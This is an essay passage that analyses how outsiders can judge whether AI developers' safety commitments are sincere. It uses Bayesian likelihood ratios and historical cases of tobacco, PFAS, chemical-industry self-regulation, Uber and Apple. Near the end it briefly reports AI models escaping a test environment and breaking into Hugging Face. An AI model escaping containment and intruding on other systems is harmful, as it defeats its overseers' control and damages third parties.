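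A company can also fake this signal by making vague commitments, so that nobody can prove it broke them. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and then released models that did. If the leaders were only describing their plans at the time, they broke no promise. Without a published text, an outsider can hardly tell whether they made one.

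A promise also needs someone to enforce it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers who can promise each other to work safely. Some break the promise, while others keep it and accept a loss to punish partners who don't. Only developers who promised can be punished, so those who openly work unsafely escape punishment. Public criticism can have the same effect, because if critics attack only broken promises, a company can most safely avoid criticism by making none.

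A company can't recover sunk costs, whatever it does next. CSET's examples include testbeds and other facilities for evaluating AI systems. A developer could fake this signal by presenting something it wanted anyway as a safety investment. If it spends $200 million on a computing cluster for safety tests and the same chips can train new models, it can reassign them a year later and lose very little. A secure biology laboratory would be more convincing because a software company has few other uses for one.

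Instalment costs fall due over time. *Decoding Intentions* gives the example of Anthropic, which gave up revenue for as long as it delayed releasing its first Claude chatbot. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a later, much larger case. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because it could carry out cyberattacks. It gave selected technology partners access so that they could prepare their defences.

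*The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) offered a rival explanation the same day, that Anthropic lacked the hardware to serve the model widely. If so, it gave up much less revenue than it seemed to. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June, it again restricted access to Mythos because of the model's cyber and biological capabilities. This fits the safety explanation somewhat better, since a chip shortage should ease as a company buys more, but Mythos 5 may also have been expensive to run. A founder gave better evidence that safety measures cost Anthropic revenue when he told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions.

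The easiest way to fake instalments is to stop paying them once people stop looking. Quek notes that a sender that could abandon the payments may also need to tie its hands. Safety testing is an example of such payments, since a developer has to pay for it again with each new model. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI gave testers a few days for evaluations that had previously taken weeks or months. Better tools might explain part of that reduction. To find out, an outsider would need to know which tests the company dropped.

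Reducible costs are upfront expenses that a company can partly recover later if it does what it said it would. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose internal workings people can understand. The research is expensive, but it makes later safety checks cheaper. It can also help a company find faults and sell to cautious customers, so an imitator might recover the money without doing the safety checks. An investment is better evidence of sincerity if the company can recover it only by keeping its promise. For instance, a developer could build a record-keeping system for outside auditors before any law required an audit.

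Quek also tested how people respond to these signals, in four experiments with 1,707 American adults. Expensive signals of every kind made a threat more believable, but the only cheap signals that did were reducible costs. The experiments measured how persuasive the signals were, not how accurate. An imitator's cheapest way to look sincere may therefore be a small investment with a good chance of paying for itself.

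### How far to update on one action

Outsiders don't know b or either company's costs, so they can rarely be sure that an imitator wouldn't take a particular action. They can still estimate how likely each kind of company is to take it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sincere company would take the action divided by the probability that an imitator would.

Say an observer starts with a 0.30 probability that a company is sincere. The company publishes a safety framework, which the observer expects from 80 percent of sincere companies and 40 percent of imitators. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

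(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46.

If the company instead pays for a demanding outside audit that no law requires, as 50 percent of sincere companies and 5 percent of imitators would, the probability that it is sincere rises to 0.15 / 0.185, or about 0.81. All these numbers are invented.

| Action | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sincerity if the company acts | If it does not act |
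|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a framework | 2 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Pays for a voluntary audit | 10 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

Paying for the audit is much stronger evidence of sincerity than publishing a framework, even though only half of the sincere companies in this example would pay for the audit and most would publish a framework. Not publishing a framework is slightly stronger evidence against sincerity than not paying for the audit, because sincere companies rarely fail to publish one.

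The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 0.05 would reach only about 0.34 after the audit, so two people can agree on how informative an action is and still disagree about whether the company is sincere.

Evidence from several actions is easier to combine using odds, the probability that the company is sincere divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 0.30 is odds of 3 to 7, and each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Suppose the company publishes a framework, signs an industry pledge and funds a university safety centre, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the three actions are independent evidence, their combined ratio is 8, which raises the probability from 0.30 to about 0.77.

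That would be a mistake if all three actions came from one public-relations plan. The correct ratio for the second action compares how likely each kind of company is to take it *given that it has already taken the first*. If adopting the plan means doing all three, both kinds of company are certain to take the second and third actions after the first, so each of those actions has a ratio of 1 and the probability that the company is sincere stays at 0.46. If the plan leaves a little room for choice, so that after each step a sincere company takes the next with probability 0.95 and an imitator with probability 0.90, the probability after all three is only about 0.49.

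An outsider can look for signs that several actions came from one plan, such as a shared announcement date or budget. Actions are stronger evidence when different executives took them years apart, or when they please different audiences, because a company trying to impress only one audience would have had no reason to take them all. Unfavorable actions can also share a cause, as when three lawsuits against three similar state laws may all follow from one decision by the company's general counsel.

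Likelihood ratios also change over time. Rosenstock applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. If investors start rewarding companies for outside audits, imitators will look for lenient auditors. If the share of imitators paying for audits rises from 5 to 25 percent, the ratio falls from 10 to 2, and an audit becomes no more informative than a framework.

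### When a safety rule is good for business

Supporting a strict rule may not be a costly signal, even though the company has to obey the rule too, because the rule may cost its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses a dominant firm surrounded by small competitors. Cutting prices to drive them out loses money at first, whereas raising their costs can be profitable immediately. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

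In their model, the strategy is profitable if, at the dominant firm's current output, it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Suppose a rule adds $4 to small developers' cost of serving a customer and $1 to the leader's. The small developers serve fewer people, and the market price rises by $2. The leader gains $1 per customer, or $50 million if it has 50 million customers. If customers readily gave up the product when its price rose, the price might rise by only 50 cents, and the leader would lose money.

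Fixed costs, which do not depend on the number of customers, can also help the leader by pushing smaller companies out of the market. A $3 million audit is 0.6 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.006 percent for one earning $50 billion. The three state laws reduce this advantage by setting a revenue threshold, but a company just above it still bears the full cost.

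An imitator in the leader's position gains more than it loses by supporting such a rule. It would support the rule even if doing so did nothing for its reputation, so its support cannot meet the separating condition. This is the main difficulty in interpreting developers' endorsements of state safety bills.

Regulators encountered the pattern long before AI. Bruce Yandle joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, but he found that companies were sometimes afraid of losing costly rules. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with the example of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal liquor while the bars were shut.

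A rule that helps a large AI developer may still prevent accidents, just as closing the bars may have been good policy even though bootleggers profited from it. The developer may also be sincere, since a careful company gains when a rule binds its less careful rivals. Both the desire for profit and concern for safety are reasons to support the rule, so a company's support alone doesn't show which one mattered.

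A company's response to an amendment can help show whether it supports a bill for safety or to burden its rivals. Suppose a bill requires yearly audits, and a legislator proposes that the state pay for the audits of smaller developers. Every model would still be audited, but the largest developer would lose its cost advantage. A company that supports the bill for safety should keep supporting it, while one that wanted to burden its rivals would no longer have a reason to. Exempting smaller developers would be a worse test, because a sincere company might oppose the exemption, arguing that small models can be dangerous too, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047.

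If a legislator proposes to keep the audit fee but let auditors skip the most demanding tests, a company that cares about safety should object, while one that only wants its rivals to pay the fee has no reason to. The company's public statements about such amendments are weak evidence, because it can easily make them without meaning them. Drafts its lobbyists sent to legislators, and the positions of trade associations it funds, are better evidence of what it wanted.

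## Tobacco, chemical and technology companies whose private records later came out

Outsiders seldom see a company's lobbying drafts or internal risk estimates, so they can rarely check whether they have interpreted its public conduct correctly. Lawsuits and leaks have made this possible for a few companies. Cigarette makers, two chemical producers and Uber all gave public assurances that differed from what their staff wrote to one another. To check the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, economists could use pollution records that US law requires from both members and non-members.

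### The Frank Statement and the tobacco companies' own files

In December 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response to growing public concern about smoking. They hired a public relations firm and, on 4 January 1954, published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. In it, they called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". According to *The Alleged Racketeering Acts*, a list from the US government's later case against the companies, they also promised to support disinterested research into smoking and to share the results with the public.

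The US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade bodies in 1999 under racketeering law, which covers organised patterns of fraud. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a ruling on the companies' appeal, summarises a nine-month trial with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In internal papers, the companies treated it as fact that smoking causes disease, but in public they called it an open question for more than forty years. They studied how nicotine creates addiction, designed cigarettes to sustain it, and denied doing so. By the early 1970s they knew that smokers of low-tar brands make up for the missing nicotine by puffing more often and inhaling more deeply, but they kept selling those brands to people worried about their health.

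The companies paid for research through a joint body later called the Council for Tobacco Research, but some of the money went to "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits. In 1953 the companies had also agreed not to advertise their cigarettes as less risky than a rival's, which removed much of the commercial reason to make safer ones. However, the trial court found no proof of the government's allegation that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

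Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies on 17 August 2006. Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) reprints the introduction to her opinion, in which she wrote that they sold cigarettes "with a single-minded focus on their financial success". The companies had argued that their 1954 pledges were not false when made and that they kept them for decades afterward. Some of the executives who signed the pledges may have meant them. Their successors suppressed research and destroyed documents, so it is very hard to believe that the companies kept the pledges.

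Unlike the other defendants, Liggett, the smallest, admitted in the 1990s that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. It also restricted its own advertising and helped federal and state lawyers pursue the other companies. Kessler found that it had left the conspiracy and was unlikely to commit fraud again. Liggett had less to lose by confessing than Philip Morris did, because it sold mostly discount cigarettes and did little consumer advertising. It also had its own lawsuits to settle. Still, its rivals could not have made the same admissions without wrecking their defence in court.

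### Seventeen years of argument over corrective statements

Kessler could not make the companies pay much money. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law could be used only to prevent future fraud. That ended the government's claim to $280 billion of past profits and ruled out programmes to help smokers quit. Instead, Kessler banned terms such as "light" and "mild" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about smoking, nicotine, low-tar cigarettes, cigarette design and secondhand smoke.

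According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010, and Kessler settled the wording of the statements in November 2012. The companies appealed again. In 2015 the appeals court struck out a sentence saying that they had "deliberately deceived the American public", and in 2017 it struck out "Here is the truth". The first advertisements appeared in November 2017, more than eleven years after the order, and statements reached cigarette packs a year later.

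Signs with the corrective statements did not appear in shops until July 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements* explains that the companies controlled displays at about 200,000 shops through contracts with retailers, who wanted a say in any order that affected them. NACS, the convenience stores' trade association, wrote that it and the tobacco companies had fought any requirement for signs for 17 years. The order required shops to display the signs only until 30 June 2025, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *Starting July 1, Tobacco Companies Must Post Signs About Health Risks*.

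Printing a few sentences costs a cigarette company very little, so the length of the fight suggests that the companies expected the statements to lose them customers or lawsuits, or that they objected strongly to a forced confession. Their objections had some legal merit, since judges twice agreed that the wording went too far. But the companies also gained from each year of delay, whether or not their objections succeeded.

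### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFAS

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down in the environment or the human body. DuPont used one of them, PFOA (also known as C8), to make Teflon. Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont, obtained internal documents about these chemicals. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 of these documents with the published science.

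In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology found that materials used with Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses, and recommended handling them "with extreme care". A 1970 memo recorded that the company's laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 two dogs died two days after a single dose of a closely related compound. DuPont published none of these results. It also didn't report its evidence of harm to the EPA, although a 1976 law required it to.

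In 1980 DuPont and 3M surveyed workers about their pregnancies. Two of eight pregnancies at DuPont in the period resulted in babies with eye defects, and 3M found eye changes in the fetuses of rats exposed to the chemical C8. DuPont moved women out of jobs that involved C8 and presented this as a precaution. In an April 1981 memo, it told employees: "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." Two cases cannot establish a cause, and DuPont promised further investigation, but managers took the evidence seriously enough to reassign staff while withholding it from the women concerned.

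An earlier episode at DuPont shows how a company can come to believe something convenient. Its physician found that workers near Teflon had raised liver enzymes nearly four times as often as a comparison group. The company sent the tests to two laboratories, and their results followed the same trends, but the laboratories used different ranges for "normal". DuPont adopted the wider range and reported internally that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem. A manager who read only that report could have sincerely reassured the public.

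In 1991 DuPont decided that it did not need to notify the EPA because it knew of no health hazard. The EPA took action in 2004, after Bilott's litigation had exposed the documents. DuPont settled for $16.45 million, including $6.2 million for environmental projects. Gaber and colleagues describe the penalty as the largest of its kind at the time. The whole settlement equalled roughly six days of DuPont's revenue from PFOA, which was about $1 billion a year. In 2006 a DuPont vice president wrote that the EPA needed to announce, "like first thing tomorrow", that Teflon products were safe and that PFOA had no known effects on human health.

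3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA and a related chemical. An in-house DuPont lawyer gave the reason in an email: "it is too persistent in the environment and gets into our blood". DuPont had bought PFOA from 3M, and it responded by making the chemical itself. Yet in 1988 DuPont had promised to stop producing CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, so anyone who judged its handling of one chemical by its record on the other would have been badly wrong.

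A plaintiff's lawyer gathered these 39 documents, so they probably show the companies at their worst. They are also incomplete. Gaber and colleagues concluded that the companies mainly suppressed unfavourable research, and that these documents did not show them funding favourable research. But *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* quotes other internal documents that describe a strategy to "command the science".

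### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 and made every member adopt it.

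The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes required these practices but set no performance targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but it chose the amount, and King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could have counted. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to verify. The association never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Today's AI safety frameworks are similar in one important way, because each developer writes its own.

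King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions, for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the quantity that triggers emergency reporting after a spill. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. For every industry and year, they then predicted a plant's emissions E* from its number of employees s:

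E* = α + β₁s + β₂s².

A plant's relative emissions are the standardized difference between its actual and predicted emissions (E − E*). Plants with positive scores emit more than predicted for their size and type.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known companies. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it can easily miss an effect. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly. The data are good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement.

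The main difficulty is that companies chose to join. A company might have joined because it expected trouble cutting its pollution, and a simple comparison would then make the code look responsible for a problem that came first. To avoid this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more willing to join, and membership would then cover its Louisiana plants too, although nothing about those plants had changed. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plants.

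Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase equals about four years of lost progress. The draft, which used a smaller sample, found no effect on average and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in some analyses. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the paper nor its draft found the reduction that the code promised.

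In contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same economists, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and can damage the whole industry's reputation, as Bhopal did, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. So members may have followed the code most closely where it served their own interests.

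Asked about the research in 2002, the association said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory across the whole programme from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on average. An auditor who certifies a plant's management system may not check whether its emissions have fallen. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen 45 percent since 2017 and their hazardous air pollutants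 have risen 2 percent. Neither figure shows the programme's effect without figures for non-members.

### The Uber Files

Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, leaked more than 124,000 internal documents dated 2013 to 2017 to *The Guardian*. The newspaper shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, and the two organizations published their findings in July 2022.

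In January 2015 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told a conference in Munich that he wanted a new partnership with European cities. That April, during a raid on Uber's Amsterdam office, he ordered staff to hit the "kill switch", which cut the office's computers off from company data. Journalists counted at least twelve uses of it during raids in several countries. A spokesperson for Kalanick said that such tools protected customers' privacy and the company's intellectual property. Many companies can lock their computers remotely for those reasons, but they do not usually do so in response to a raid.

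Uber was charging American passengers a "Safe Rides Fee" in January 2016, when a colleague warned Kalanick that taxi drivers might attack Uber drivers at a protest in Paris. According to the documents, he replied that it was worth it and that violence would guarantee success. His spokesperson denied that he had ever suggested exploiting violence at the expense of drivers' safety.

Uber's compliance could also be misleading. In July 2015 it suspended UberPop, a French service that used drivers without professional licences, after police detained two of its managers. The leaked messages show that Uber had been talking privately to the economy minister, Emmanuel Macron, and expected easier licensing rules in return, although to the public the company seemed to be giving in to the law. Macron later said he had only been doing his job.

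### Which public signals pointed the right way

The table lists what outsiders, or in one case employees, could see before the records became public. A signal pointed the right way if it would have moved an observer towards believing what the records later showed.

| Case | Signal visible at the time | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Joint pledge in 1954 to put health first | Wrong |
| Tobacco | The "open question" position, unchanged as independent evidence grew | Right |
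| Tobacco | Liggett's admissions and help to prosecutors | Right: it had broken with the others |
| PFAS | Statements that C8 had no known ill effects | Wrong |
| PFAS | DuPont's removal of women from jobs involving C8 | Right: managers were worried |
| PFAS | 3M's decision to stop production | Right about the hazard, unclear about the motive |
| Responsible Care | Membership and signed self-assessments | Wrong about pollution, right about accidents |
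| Responsible Care | Emissions in the federal database | Right |
| Uber | Speeches about partnership with cities | Wrong |
| Uber | Continuing services that courts had banned | Right |
| Uber | Suspending UberPop in France | Wrong: it was also a bargaining move |

General promises were the worst guide to whether a company was sincere. An insincere company could make any of them in an advertisement or a speech, and the tobacco companies made theirs jointly, so the number of signatories added little to its value as evidence. Several of the better signals were actions that were hard to reconcile with the company's public statements. DuPont, for example, would have had no reason to move workers away from C8 if it had believed its own comparison of the chemical with table salt.

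The tobacco companies kept saying it was an "open question" whether smoking causes disease, and this was informative because their position never changed. A company that pays for honest research should sometimes announce a result that hurts its sales. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, an outsider could already have asked what evidence would change the companies' minds. Later signals were harder to interpret. Philip Morris came to support federal regulation while it was still appealing the fraud judgment, and the industry lobbied for state laws that overrode stricter local ones.

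### Companies whose records never opened

The telling signals are easy to pick out once the answer is known. These cases make it even easier, because company records usually become public after someone sues or an employee leaks them, and companies that kept their promises rarely appear in such archives. Estimating a likelihood ratio requires data on both sincere companies and imitators, but the archives cover almost only imitators that were caught.

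Suppose that 50 sincere companies and 50 imitators all publish a safety pledge, and that lawsuits later open the files of 20 imitators and one sincere company. A historian who read those files would find that 20 of the 21 pledges came from imitators, and might conclude that a pledge is a warning sign. In fact every company made one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the pledge is no evidence either way. (These numbers are invented.)

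The released files are incomplete. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* notes that settlements and the racketeering ruling forced the companies to release their documents, but they still withhold some as privileged or confidential. Other documents no longer exist. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the trial court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million in 2004 because eleven senior executives had broken an order to preserve evidence.

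This problem affects the evidence on Responsible Care least. Nearly all chemical production fell under the emissions law, so the economists could compare members with non-members whether or not anyone had sued them. They found worse pollution but fewer accidents under the programme, a more mixed result than the stories from the archives. Anyone who knew only the tobacco and PFAS files would probably have expected the programme to achieve nothing.

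### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers, like DuPont, know more about their products than their regulators do. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) argues that AI companies do much of the research on AI safety and have become more secretive about their results. DuPont had a legal duty to report substantial risks but did not do so for years, and the EPA acted only after a private lawsuit uncovered the evidence. California's SB 53 also relies on developers to report incidents, and its maximum penalty for a violation is far smaller than DuPont's settlement.

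Outsiders can test AI models more easily than they could study PFAS. Until at least 1990, scientists could not buy the radioactively labelled PFOA they needed to trace the chemical through the body. Anyone can test a released AI model, although outsiders cannot test models that a company uses only internally. Tobacco companies had findings about a disease that was already killing their customers, while an AI developer's files on catastrophic risk would mostly contain forecasts and test results. Two honest employees could disagree about those, so a public reassurance that conflicted with a private worry would be weaker proof of deceit than in the tobacco case.

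Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called the demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Such a demand is a poor test of guilt for AI developers, because a company with nothing to hide may also want better evidence before it accepts a costly rule, particularly when the harm has not yet happened.

The comparison is weakest on public warnings. Cigarette executives denied that their product was dangerous, whereas in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An observer looking for tobacco-style denial would therefore clear them too easily. Hiscott describes a cynical reading in which industry leaders stress the danger so that they seem the only people able to manage it and gain influence over their own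 regulation. They may equally believe what they signed. A developer loses few customers by warning about AI in general. Liggett's admission was more convincing because it concerned the product Liggett was selling and came with evidence for the prosecutors. The nearest equivalent would be a developer that gave a regulator damaging test results about a model already on the market, before anyone demanded them.

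## Complying in letter and complying in effect

Companies obey rules they opposed in different ways, and how they comply can reveal more than the fact that they did. Suppose a law requires developers to test each new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks and to publish the results before release. One developer gives outside specialists the finished model and publishes everything they find, starting months before the law takes effect. Another runs the cheapest test that fits the wording, on the last permitted day. A third tests a weakened version of the model, which meets the requirement, but the public learns nothing useful. If the law instead only requires each company to keep its own published promise about testing, a developer can also comply by rewriting the promise.

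Thorough and minimal compliance both avoid the penalty, so fear of the penalty can't explain why a company would pay for thorough compliance. If the minimum test costs $500,000 and hiring specialists to test more thoroughly costs $4 million, a developer that hires the specialists must expect at least $3.5 million of benefit from the extra work, including any gain in reputation or sales. Minimal compliance is harder to interpret, because a sincere company might do the minimum under a rule it considers useless and spend the money on better precautions. A company that works to defeat a rule's purpose gives clearer evidence, because an indifferent company wouldn't bother.

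### Claims that a rule is impossible to meet

Companies often warn that they cannot comply, or that complying would ruin them. A famous case concerns vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer. At the time, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allowed 500 parts per million of the gas in air. That October it cut the limit to 1 part per million, averaged over an eight-hour shift.

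The plastics industry's trade association had told OSHA that producers could not reach such a level. A study for the association estimated that closing the plants would cost as many as 2.2 million jobs and at least $65 billion. The industry sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the standard in January 1975, ruling that OSHA could demand more than existing technology achieved. Producers met the limit within about eighteen months. Goodrich developed a way to strip leftover gas out of the plastic and licensed it to competitors.

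The US Office of Technology Assessment (1995) reported in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* that the industry spent between $228 million and $278 million to meet the standard. That was roughly a quarter of the cost OSHA's own consultant had predicted, which was about $1 billion. The trade association's forecast was much further off because it assumed that the plants would close, but it may still have been sincere. Producers had little reason to look for a cheaper process while they hoped to stop the rule, so they did not yet know that one existed.

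One famous case can mislead, since people remember the worst forecasts. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules. Counting a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within 25 percent of it, they found that forecasts of total cost were too high for about half of the rules and too low for only a few. Most of these forecasts came from regulators, who had no profits to protect. Overestimating is therefore a common mistake, and an observer should suspect a company of exaggerating only if its forecast was too high by much more than the regulator's.

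The economists also separated the cost per unit of pollution removed from the number of units. Suppose a regulator predicts that companies will remove 100,000 tons at $1,000 a ton, for a total of $100 million, but they remove only 60,000 tons at that price and spend $60 million. The forecast of total cost was far too high even though the forecast of unit cost was correct. Harrington and colleagues found many errors of this kind. For ordinary rules from the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA, forecasts of unit cost were too low about as often as they were too high. Some companies removed less pollution than predicted because they had polluted less than expected to begin with, and others because they had not fully complied. Someone who hears that a rule turned out to be cheap should therefore ask whether companies did what it required.

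An observer can also check whether a company acts on its own forecast. A listed company that tells legislators a bill would destroy its business should tell its shareholders the same, and securities law penalises it for misleading them. If the company describes the bill as a minor risk in its filings, its warning to legislators was probably exaggerated.

### Apple's response to the Epic injunction

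Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over the rules of its App Store. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's claims, but she ordered Apple under California's Unfair Competition Law to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple appealed, and the order took effect in January 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

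Apple then let developers apply to link to their own websites. It charged a 27 percent commission on anything a customer bought within seven days of following the link, compared with its usual 30 percent inside an app. It restricted how the link could look and where developers could put it, and it showed customers a full-screen warning before they left the app.

Apple kept $3 of a $10 purchase made inside the app. It kept $2.70 if the purchase was made through the link, and the developer then had to pay someone else to process the card. If processing cost 30 cents, the developer saved nothing, and it also lost every customer whom the warning put off. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied. An outsider could have predicted the low uptake from the published fee on the first day.

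Gonzalez Rogers later saw the records, and in April 2025 she found Apple in contempt. The records showed that Apple had considered charging no commission and had worked out how each option would affect its revenue. Phil Schiller, who ran the App Store, had argued against the fee, but the chief executive, Tim Cook, sided with the finance team. The judge also found that a finance executive had lied under oath about when Apple chose the figure. She barred Apple from charging anything on purchases through links and asked federal prosecutors to consider a criminal case.

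Apple changed its rules within days and appealed again. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, refused to suspend the order in June 2025. That December it upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on any commission went too far. It sent the question of a reasonable fee back to the lower court. Apple's claim that it deserved some payment for its technology was therefore not a pretext, and the evidence against the company is that it chose a fee high enough to make the links pointless.

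### Cigarette advertising after the 1998 settlement

A company can also obey a rule completely and move the conduct somewhere the rule does not cover. In November 1998 the largest American cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states. They agreed to stop advertising on billboards and public transport, to stop using cartoon characters, and not to target young people, directly or indirectly, in any of their advertising.

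In *The Master Settlement Agreement with the Tobacco Industry and Cigarette Advertising in Magazines* (2001), Charles King and Michael Siegel tracked advertising spending for 15 cigarette brands in 38 magazines from 1995 to 2000. They classified a magazine as youth-oriented if at least 15 percent of its readers, or at least two million of them, were aged 12 to 17. They classified a brand as a youth brand if more than 5 percent of the teenage smokers in a national survey smoked it.

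| Spending in millions of 2000 dollars | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 brands, all 38 magazines | 219.3 | 291.1 | 216.9 |
| Youth brands in youth-oriented magazines | 58.5 | 67.4 | 59.6 |

The companies' spending on magazine advertising rose by a third in the year the billboards came down, as one would expect if they had moved their advertising there. It fell back in 2000, after public criticism and after Philip Morris withdrew advertisements from some magazines, so the move may have been brief. King and Siegel could not observe what the companies would have spent without the settlement. Their finding that young people's exposure hardly changed is more robust. In 2000, advertisements for youth brands still reached more than 80 percent of young Americans, an average of 17 times each.

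The companies took down the billboards and kept the other specific promises, which anyone could easily check. Their broad promise not to target young people had little visible effect on their magazine advertising.

California's SB 53 has a gap that could allow something similar. Developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded this did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion anyway, but this is weak evidence of openness because Hugging Face, the victim, could have disclosed it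 too.

### When the company writes its own rule

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives officials the means to check their claims. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to settle several questions, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

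Until it does, a vague framework is the least risky way to comply. A promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break. A promise to delay any model that fails a named test is more useful, but it carries more legal risk and could force the company to delay a release. The fine is a small part of that risk. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, and the developer in the earlier example, which would lose $30 million of profit for each week of delay, would lose that much in under six hours. A finding that it had broken its promise could cost it far more than the fine, by alarming customers or helping other plaintiffs.

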